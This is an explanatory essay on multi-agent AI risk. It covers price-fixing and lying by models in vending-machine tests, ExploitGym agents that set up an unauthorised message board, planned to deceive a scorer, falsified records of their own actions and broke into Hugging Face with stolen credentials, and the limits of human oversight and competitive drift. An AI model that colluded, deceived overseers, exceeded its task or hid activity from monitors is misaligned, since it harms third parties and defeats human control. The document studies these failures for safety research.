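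Language-model agents can form cartels more openly. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending businesses, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and that it disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Training that makes an agent harder to exploit may also make it more likely to collude against customers.

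### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence about collusion among AI agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

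On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into the programs. Submitting these codes would have earned them full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so they began a large joint effort to deceive the scorer.

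The agents became surprisingly well organised. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Agents announced "holds" on shared resources and gave each other time to veto risky steps. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Some also gave up their own chances of success. Agents looked for others with little working time left and asked them to try experiments that could end their runs. One reluctant agent agreed after another argued that the information would save hundreds of others.

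The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working login credentials on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to extract private data. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. About 700 eventually took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board at its height. OpenAI's report on the incident says the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

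Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Until 19 July, OpenAI had not detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack.

Few agents resisted. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A few dozen active agents didn't join the attack, but they had not necessarily refused to.

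In one case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials and the way in, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agents could clearly restrain each other, but they mostly used this ability to coordinate the project and seldom to question it.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that wanted urgent containment appealed to the message board itself.

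### What made so many agents join?

The incident met one of Drexler's six conditions, a large number of agents, but failed most of the others. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The attackers had similar objectives, worked for days and could see each other's results. Agents that stayed out of the attack did not stop it, although one that alerted a person might have.

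Drexler could therefore say that the incident doesn't refute his proposal. But OpenAI had tried to meet the condition on communication, and the agents got around it. Once they could talk, they also built up the shared knowledge that Drexler's design would deny them. These agents were far from superintelligent, so Yudkowsky's worry that capable systems will get around such arrangements now looks more serious. However, the agents worked together by asking for help, sharing files and following others, not through the precise mutual prediction that Yudkowsky described.

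The agents could have failed together because they had similar training and many had impossible tasks, so they might have looked for ways to cheat even without communicating. The behaviour could also have spread from agent to agent. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that the break-in worked. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Both explanations seem to apply, with the message board turning a common tendency to cheat into a joint attack.

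The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that many agents could turn harmful at once, without any long-term plan, because something in their shared surroundings triggers the same response in all of them. A safety test that looks only for an agent with a consistent hidden goal could miss this kind of correlated failure.

The 90 per cent figure is not good evidence of a general rate of collusion, because the 1,200 agents were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. An agent was likely to find the board only if it was already looking for a way around its task. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that can complete its task has much less reason to seek help.

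Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised this to unofficial channels. In some training runs, agents earned rewards for communicating without permission. The internal model had also trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board. Its instances may have learned to collude through rewards that a more careful developer could have avoided.

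Monitoring was only partly off during the tests. OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards, including filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure what the models could do, but some security monitoring was still running. On 27 June it raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using a message board during an earlier ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had taken over the service and spent two days repairing it. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day. People had evidence of collusion before the attack on Hugging Face, but those in charge of responding didn't grasp its importance.

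The investigation's main numbers are probably about right, since they are based on message logs and nearly complete transcripts, but its tallies of what agents intended are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The agents made errors that took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. Some attackers had also learned to falsify records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, although all those found were small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from a few omissions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

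### Different models, developers and roles

Using more varied agents makes correlated failure less likely. In the five-agent model, where a disaster takes three misaligned agents, the risk falls from 5.4 to 1.8 per cent if the agents' alignment is decided jointly a tenth of the time instead of half. If it were still decided jointly half the time, adding agents could never bring the risk below 5 per cent. But when one misaligned agent is enough to cause a disaster, variety raises the risk, because at least one agent is more likely to be misaligned.

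There is little evidence that variety works in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch, which is sensible but not an experimental result. Wijk and colleagues offer some support, having found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. But no other model analysed the same transcripts, so the problem may not be limited to models reviewing similar models.

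Using separate developers could prevent a flaw in one company's training from affecting every agent. But agents from different developers could still share flaws, because developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and reward similar kinds of success. The agents in the AI Village that persuaded one another of a charity's approval came from several developers. The Foundation also reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. Two companies' models have therefore coordinated without authorisation with other agents from the same company. Neither case shows whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would have worked together or exposed each other.

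Better evidence supports giving a system the specific job of checking. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that examines risky actions before an agent can take them, on a sample of the records from the incident. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reviewer came from the same company as the attackers, so its role may have mattered more than its origin. The agents on the message board had no such role and could gain from the attack's success. However, the reviewer examined old records, so the attackers had no chance to persuade or deceive it.

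OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. This is the largest effect reported for any remedy, and it comes from changing each agent's behaviour rather than having agents restrain each other. In the five-agent model, cutting each agent's chance of misalignment from 10 to 0.1 per cent would reduce the risk from 41 to about 0.5 per cent, even if one misaligned agent were enough to cause harm. Mutual checks may make imperfect alignment less dangerous, but they are a poor substitute for better alignment when a single failure can do irreversible harm.

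## Whether people keep real influence inside human-AI networks

A human-AI network that depended on people's knowledge, labour and approval would have to keep them involved, and as members they might keep it aligned with human interests. A single superintelligent agent might not need people once it was running.

People can be involved in a system without influencing it. Someone who stands beside a broken thermostat all day has no control over the temperature of the house, whereas someone who sets a working one to 20 degrees and leaves still controls it.

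### Votes that never decide anything

People have counterfactual influence over an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something different. For a choice between A and B, we can measure this as

influence = Pr(A, if people want A) − Pr(A, if people want B),

where the two cases differ only in what people want and what follows from it. The measure is 1 if people always get their way, 0 if their wishes make no difference, and negative if the system tends to do the opposite of what they want.

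Suppose that a committee has three AI agents with four votes each and one person with one vote, and that a proposal needs seven of the 13 votes. Any two agents can pass it without the person, and one agent can't pass it even with the person's help. The person votes every time and is often on the winning side, but never changes the result. If the committee raises the threshold to nine votes, two agents will need the person's support. If each agent is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the person's one vote will then decide the result three-eighths of the time.

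Luxembourg was once a powerless voter. From 1958 to 1972, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes from the six member states. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The votes of the other five always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

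People can also have influence that doesn't show up in a record of who approved what. If agents drop every plan they expect a person to reject, that person may approve everything they see and still have a great deal of influence. In the opposite case, a network persuades people to want what it was going to do anyway, so they always get what they want but have no influence.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It has two conditions:

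- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- Tracing: we can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A network that ordered the right medicines for a hospital would still fail the tracing condition if nobody involved understood how it might go wrong. A network that ignored patients' needs would fail the tracking condition, even if a manager knowingly released it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a system could meet both while nobody was watching it.

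The hope that people will keep real influence inside human-AI networks depends on three premises: people supply something the network needs, they can judge what they approve, and they can withhold what they supply.

### Do networks need people?

Chess shows how people can become less useful to the machines they work with. In 1998 Garry Kasparov helped introduce a form of chess in which each player used a computer. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs then kept improving. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult them, but top-level games now nearly always end in draws, which suggests that a human partner seldom finds a winning idea that the opponent's program has missed.

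Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

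Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but we can't tell from these studies whether dividing the work was the cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are weaker than those of late 2026.

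People still help with some tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own. Anthropic's swarms of agents built computer games that had confusing interfaces and ran too fast for people to play, whether or not the swarm had assigned roles or a chief executive. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in games and need significant human direction.

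Better models may close these gaps in skill. People will probably remain a good source of information about what they want, but only a network that aims to serve them has much use for that information. So the need for people's input can't be what keeps a network aligned, because that need exists only if the network is already aligned to some extent.

### Can people judge what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

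People can also defer to AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This is evidence against a general tendency to obey machines, but it doesn't show that people are good overseers. Someone who rejects good and bad proposals alike influences the outcome without judging the proposals well. The experiment also tested only how people respond to advice, and an overseer of AI agents often has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

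In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent fault, which the available checks did not reveal. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

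A much larger study of people overseeing a coding agent comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each action. In "auto mode", a separate AI check reviews the actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through each session, were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The AI check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

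People added very little to the AI check, rejecting only six commands that it had allowed. If a rejection by either had been enough to block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people might take more care when their own files are at risk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises the whole field because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning.

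Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. Plans may be wrong more often than single actions, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people judge plans well. Still, it gives some reason to ask for people's judgment at the start of a task. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, calls this steering, which means that users set the task, limits and permissions before the agent begins. The institute says that monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards are also necessary, but finds that all three have limits.

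People's judgment may get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. She argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately pausing the agents' work, rotating overseers, and training overseers to maintain their skills. They also warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from the responses of people who no longer check carefully.

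### The arithmetic of review

Even careful reviewers can read only so much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one minute each, a full review would have taken

70,000 ÷ 5 = 14,000 minutes a day, or about 233 hours.

Reading the agents' messages would occupy about 29 people full-time on eight-hour days, with no time to discuss a suspicious message or read the much longer records of what the agents did. A network that produced 100 times as much would need about 2,900 reviewers.

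Sampling makes the job manageable, since one person could read 1 per cent of the messages in less than two and a half hours a day. If a harmful project involved 100 messages, the reviewer would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the harm depended on a single message, the chance would be 1 per cent. The reviewer would also have to recognise the message as harmful.

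Agents can instead choose which cases a person sees, and choosing well can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's. However, when agents choose the cases, people depend on them for everything they don't see, as Wijk and colleagues did when they investigated the attack.

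### Can people refuse?

Most people who use AI agents can still stop them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use. Of these, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But people appeared to be involved in only 67 per cent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

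People also delegate more as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention.

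The defaults have since moved in the same direction. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. If the company's experiment is a good guide, the change makes users safer. Users also refuse individual actions less often, and more of their influence depends on the AI check and on whether the agent consults them. On the most complex tasks, Claude already stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so an agent trying to avoid correction could ask less often.

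Refusal is even weaker in the hybrid network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks. Suppose such a network needs a technician to mix two chemicals. The technician supplies something the network needs, can judge whether the mixture is right, and is free to turn the job down. All three premises seem to hold, but only for the mixing, because the technician may have no idea what the mixture is for.

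Turning the job down may not stop the project either. If the network can ask 100 technicians, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Each technician has almost no influence alone, although they could stop the project if they all refused. To refuse together, they would need to know what they were contributing to and have a way to organise, such as a union or professional body. An employer can prevent both by dividing the work into small, separate jobs.

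Tomašev and colleagues also describe a more hopeful economy of agents, in which people mainly organise the work and verify the results. The two networks could employ the same number of people. Competition may decide which one we get, since a firm that waits for human approval can lose business to one that doesn't.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend these worries to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument runs as follows:

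1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
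5. Failures spread. For example, companies can turn economic power into political influence, and use that to gain more economic power.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second step of the argument, that governments would depend less on their citizens, is the most original. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated industry and automated police would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, and elections might continue but have less and less influence over what it does.

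*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that losing wages wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole, because people would still own the capital and receive the income from it, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. Apart from the more familiar problem of misalignment, the critique argues, the real danger is that a few people will end up with nearly all the power. The critique's guess is that universal disempowerment despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

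A small example shows how much of this both sides could accept. Suppose 100 people have a total income of 100. Wages make up 60, close to labour's long-run share of the US economy, and everyone earns the same wage. Ten of them own all the capital and receive the other 40.

| | Ten owners | Ninety others |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 46 | 54 |
| After automation, no tax | 100 | 0 |
| After automation, half of all income taxed and shared equally | 55 | 45 |

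Humanity's share of the income is 100 per cent in every row, as the critique implies. But without the tax, 90 of the 100 people lose all their income. The tax restores most of it, but they now depend on the government for all of what they receive, and the government gets its revenue from the other ten. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the government now has to stay aligned with people whose work it no longer needs.

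Another objection in the critique is that the few who remain in charge would have no clear reason to let their power slip away, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. This objection is strong if the advisers are loyal to those individuals, but weaker if the AI systems serve institutions. Shareholders or ministers could keep their formal powers while the decisions moved elsewhere, much as Britain's government acts in the name of a king who decides very little.

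Handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people and might even increase their control. This possibility is the most important challenge to the idea of influence, and the counterfactual measure supports it. If an AI system runs a city's buses and changes the routes whenever residents' needs change, the residents may have more influence than they had over human planners who ignored their letters. This holds only if the system keeps responding when people want something its operators dislike, which people who have handed over everything may find hard to check or enforce.

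In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's capacity to fight back. In Jedlička's view, they describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, as if nobody would organise, protest or change course on seeing what was happening. History gives good reason to expect conflict. But protesters need leverage, and strikes and tax revolts would lose theirs as AI took over the work. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when people might see little to resist because they were growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such a period, in which people's wealth rises while their share of economic power falls.

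### One agent with one overseer

A single agent that answered to one overseer would avoid some of these difficulties. The overseer could set the agent's goals directly, instead of trying to influence thousands of agents with different owners. If the agent followed them faithfully, the overseer's influence could be close to 1. Everyone else would have influence only through the overseer, so they would need a way to question, restrain or replace that person.

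In a network, many people can each control an agent without controlling the result. The diners in the restaurant example all had booking agents that did what they asked, but hundreds of them still went without dinner. Even if every diner had preferred a fair queue, no agent could have created one alone. A vote could have let them create one together, but an open market of agents has no vote unless somebody sets one up. If 101 people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, each person has about an 8 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, but the group always determines the result.

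One person overseeing a single agent might have as much to check as the people overseeing a network, if the agent did the whole network's work. Questioning one agent would be easier than questioning thousands, but the overseer would depend on its honesty and, when tired, could miss the decisive step. More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. If ten people each had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of catching a dangerous command, at least one of them would catch it about 77 per cent of the time. If they all trusted the same convincing explanation, the chance might be little better than for one person. This advantage isn't unique to networks, because ten people can review a single agent's work too.

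## How competition can move a whole system where no member wants to go

A firm that waits for a person to approve its agents' work may lose business to a rival that doesn't wait. The managers of both firms might prefer every firm to wait, but neither firm can bring that about alone. This is an example of competitive drift, in which a whole system moves towards outcomes that no member wants because members who resist lose out to those who don't. A distributed system could drift this way even if every agent in it started out well aligned.

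The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gave competitive drift its popular name, after the god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. The argument has four steps:

1. Members of a system compete for something, such as profit.
2. One of them finds that it can gain an edge by giving up something they all value.
3. Its rivals have to do the same, or they lose their places to others who will.
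4. Once they have all done it, nobody has an edge any more, and everyone is worse off.

In a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander writes that the competitors end up evenly matched again, but "the sacrificed value is gone forever".

### A thousand fish farms

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. The table shows what one farm earns.

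| | All the others run filters | None of the others do |
|---|---|---|
| This farm runs its filter | $700 | −$299 |
| This farm disconnects it | $999 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the farm earns $299 more without its filter. If every farmer reasons this way, each earns nothing instead of $700. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The farmers may understand this perfectly and still be unable to escape it, although a $300 monthly fine for polluting would be enough to keep the filters on.

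Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that the outlook improves if people are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake, whether that much concern for others is enough depends on the price of a filter. A farmer who disconnects a filter costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. If the farmer counts each dollar that others lose as 5 cents, this harm counts as about $50, which is less than the $299 gain. The same concern would prevent the drift if filters cost $40 a month, because the gain would then be only $39. With $300 filters, farmers would have to count each dollar that others lose as about 30 cents.

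### When nobody changes their mind

The farmers choose to disconnect, but a system can drift even if none of its members ever changes its behaviour. Suppose that 90 per cent of the AI agents in a market are careful and the rest are careless. Careful agents spend time checking their work, so they win less business, and firms make fewer copies of them. If careless agents multiply by 1.2 in each round, careful ones multiply by 5 per cent less, or 1.14. The odds that a randomly chosen agent is careful start at nine to one, and after t rounds they are

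9 × 0.95ᵗ.

| Round | Share of careful agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 43 | Just under 50% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 100 | 5% |

Careful agents lose their majority after about 43 rounds, even though no agent has become less careful and the number of careful agents is higher than ever. A smaller disadvantage only delays this. If the disadvantage is 1 per cent instead of 5, the loss takes 219 rounds. Forty-three rounds take about three and a half years if firms replace their agents every month, and about ten months if they replace them every week.

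The fish farmers could save the lake by making a promise and keeping it. But the careful agents could all keep such a promise and still nearly disappear, because the careless agents never made it. Aligning most of a population is therefore not enough if the others have a lasting advantage.

### The production web, natural selection and rogue swarms

Three arguments apply competitive drift to AI. One is about changes in the economy, another about changes in the character of AI agents, and the third about changes in the goals of groups that have already escaped control.

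In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how an economy could drift out of human control. Companies adopt software to advise managers, then use it to replace managers and eventually chief executives. Fully automated companies work faster and trade more easily with one another, so companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies grow into a "production web" whose dealings are too complex for people to judge. By the time people are sure that the web is not serving them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It then uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

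Critch attributes this to a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is agent-agnostic because we can describe it without specifying who carries out each step, and robust because another agent will take over if one refuses. If a company withdrew from the production web on principle, a competitor could take its place. Looking for the agent that caused the disaster would therefore be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on similar pressures.

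The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Critch that the story seemed to depend on AI systems that failed to serve their own users. An AI system loyal to a company's shareholders would warn them that they were heading for ruin and help them avoid it. This is a good objection to the part of the story in which people don't notice what is happening. It is less convincing about the part in which they can't stop, because a loyal adviser to one fish farmer would have to explain that disconnecting the filter is still more profitable. The adviser would help more if it could negotiate a deal with the other farmers' advisers.

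*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, focuses more on the agents' character. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their traits carry over into later generations, and that some traits help individuals spread more than others do. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. They don't need to reproduce as animals do, because a trait can carry over when a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs or a company copies a rival's successful design. He expects competition among companies and armies to favour agents that deceive, seek power and take over human roles. In the production web, by contrast, the way the companies interact could cause the damage even if the agents' traits never changed.

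Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation applies similar reasoning to rogue swarms, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These swarms compete for recruits and survival rather than customers. Anderson expects their goals to become more ambitious in three ways:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- Drift: if agents in a swarm occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious ones try harder to spread them.
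- Selection: when developers shut swarms down, deliberately or by accident, the more persistent and secretive ones survive.

Anderson calls the Hugging Face incident mixed evidence for the argument from selection. In its favour, many of the agents looked for help only after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared an earlier one without recognising what it was. But the swarm never moved on from its modest goal of doing well on a test. Its members also got stuck because many of the tasks were impossible, so getting stuck doesn't show that they were ambitious. The argument also has a gap, because a swarm might survive by having modest goals and attracting no attention.

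### Vending machines on the same street

Claude models lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, which tests AI agents under competition. The Arena is a version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

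The journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each model paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus, but management never intervened in any dispute.

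Suppose customers bought 90 bottles a day and always chose the cheapest. At $2.15, each seller would sell 30 and make $19.50. Sol could sell all 90 and make $57.60 by charging a cent less. Once all three charged $2.14, each would make $19.20, slightly less than under the agreement, and would have the same reason to cut the price again.

This is Alexander's argument on a small scale, except that the value the sellers gave up was a high price, so their customers gained. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that the parts of a system can behave well without benefiting the whole, or badly without harming it. Sol's betrayal was dishonest, but it was better for customers than a lasting cartel would have been.

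Results varied in other games. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all its runs. In four games from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, though all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

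### What happened when Anthropic removed the training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 confirms that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty, and that the company left this training out of the new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception and power-seeking were gone, but that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When it did refuse to do something unethical, it seemed to be worried about punishment rather than about right and wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account, in which the bad behaviour disappeared once the training was left out, is therefore too favourable.

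Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest ones about twice as much. The table shows each model's final balance when it ran a machine without competitors.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The missing training probably explains only part of the difference. Andon Labs suspects that at maximum effort Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it repeatedly filled its memory and had to condense it. But Anthropic blames the removal of the training for the model's weakness against scammers and in negotiation. Like a fish farmer who reconnects a filter, the company made its product more honest and less profitable while its rivals could carry on as before. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business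 skills without the dishonesty. If that succeeds, the trade-off came from a particular way of training rather than from honesty itself.

The Arena is limited evidence about real markets. Models often recognise that they are in a simulation, which may make them more willing to cheat or more cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, running a machine alone, remembered reading the paper about the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick. The model placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. The Arena also tests only how agents respond to rivals. Successful agents don't multiply from one game to the next, so it provides no direct evidence about natural selection.

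### Does bad behaviour win?

Competition also rewards sellers for giving customers what they want, and a restaurant that makes its diners ill soon loses business. Selection favours carelessness or dishonesty in agents only if it gives them an advantage.

In the vending tests, dishonest or collusive models often didn't do best. Fable 5 was the only model to propose cartels in its five games, and it finished behind both its rivals. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest average balance of any model when running a machine alone, at $15,515. But GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, was close behind at $14,428 and won three of its four Arena games. We can conclude only that both honest and dishonest models can win.

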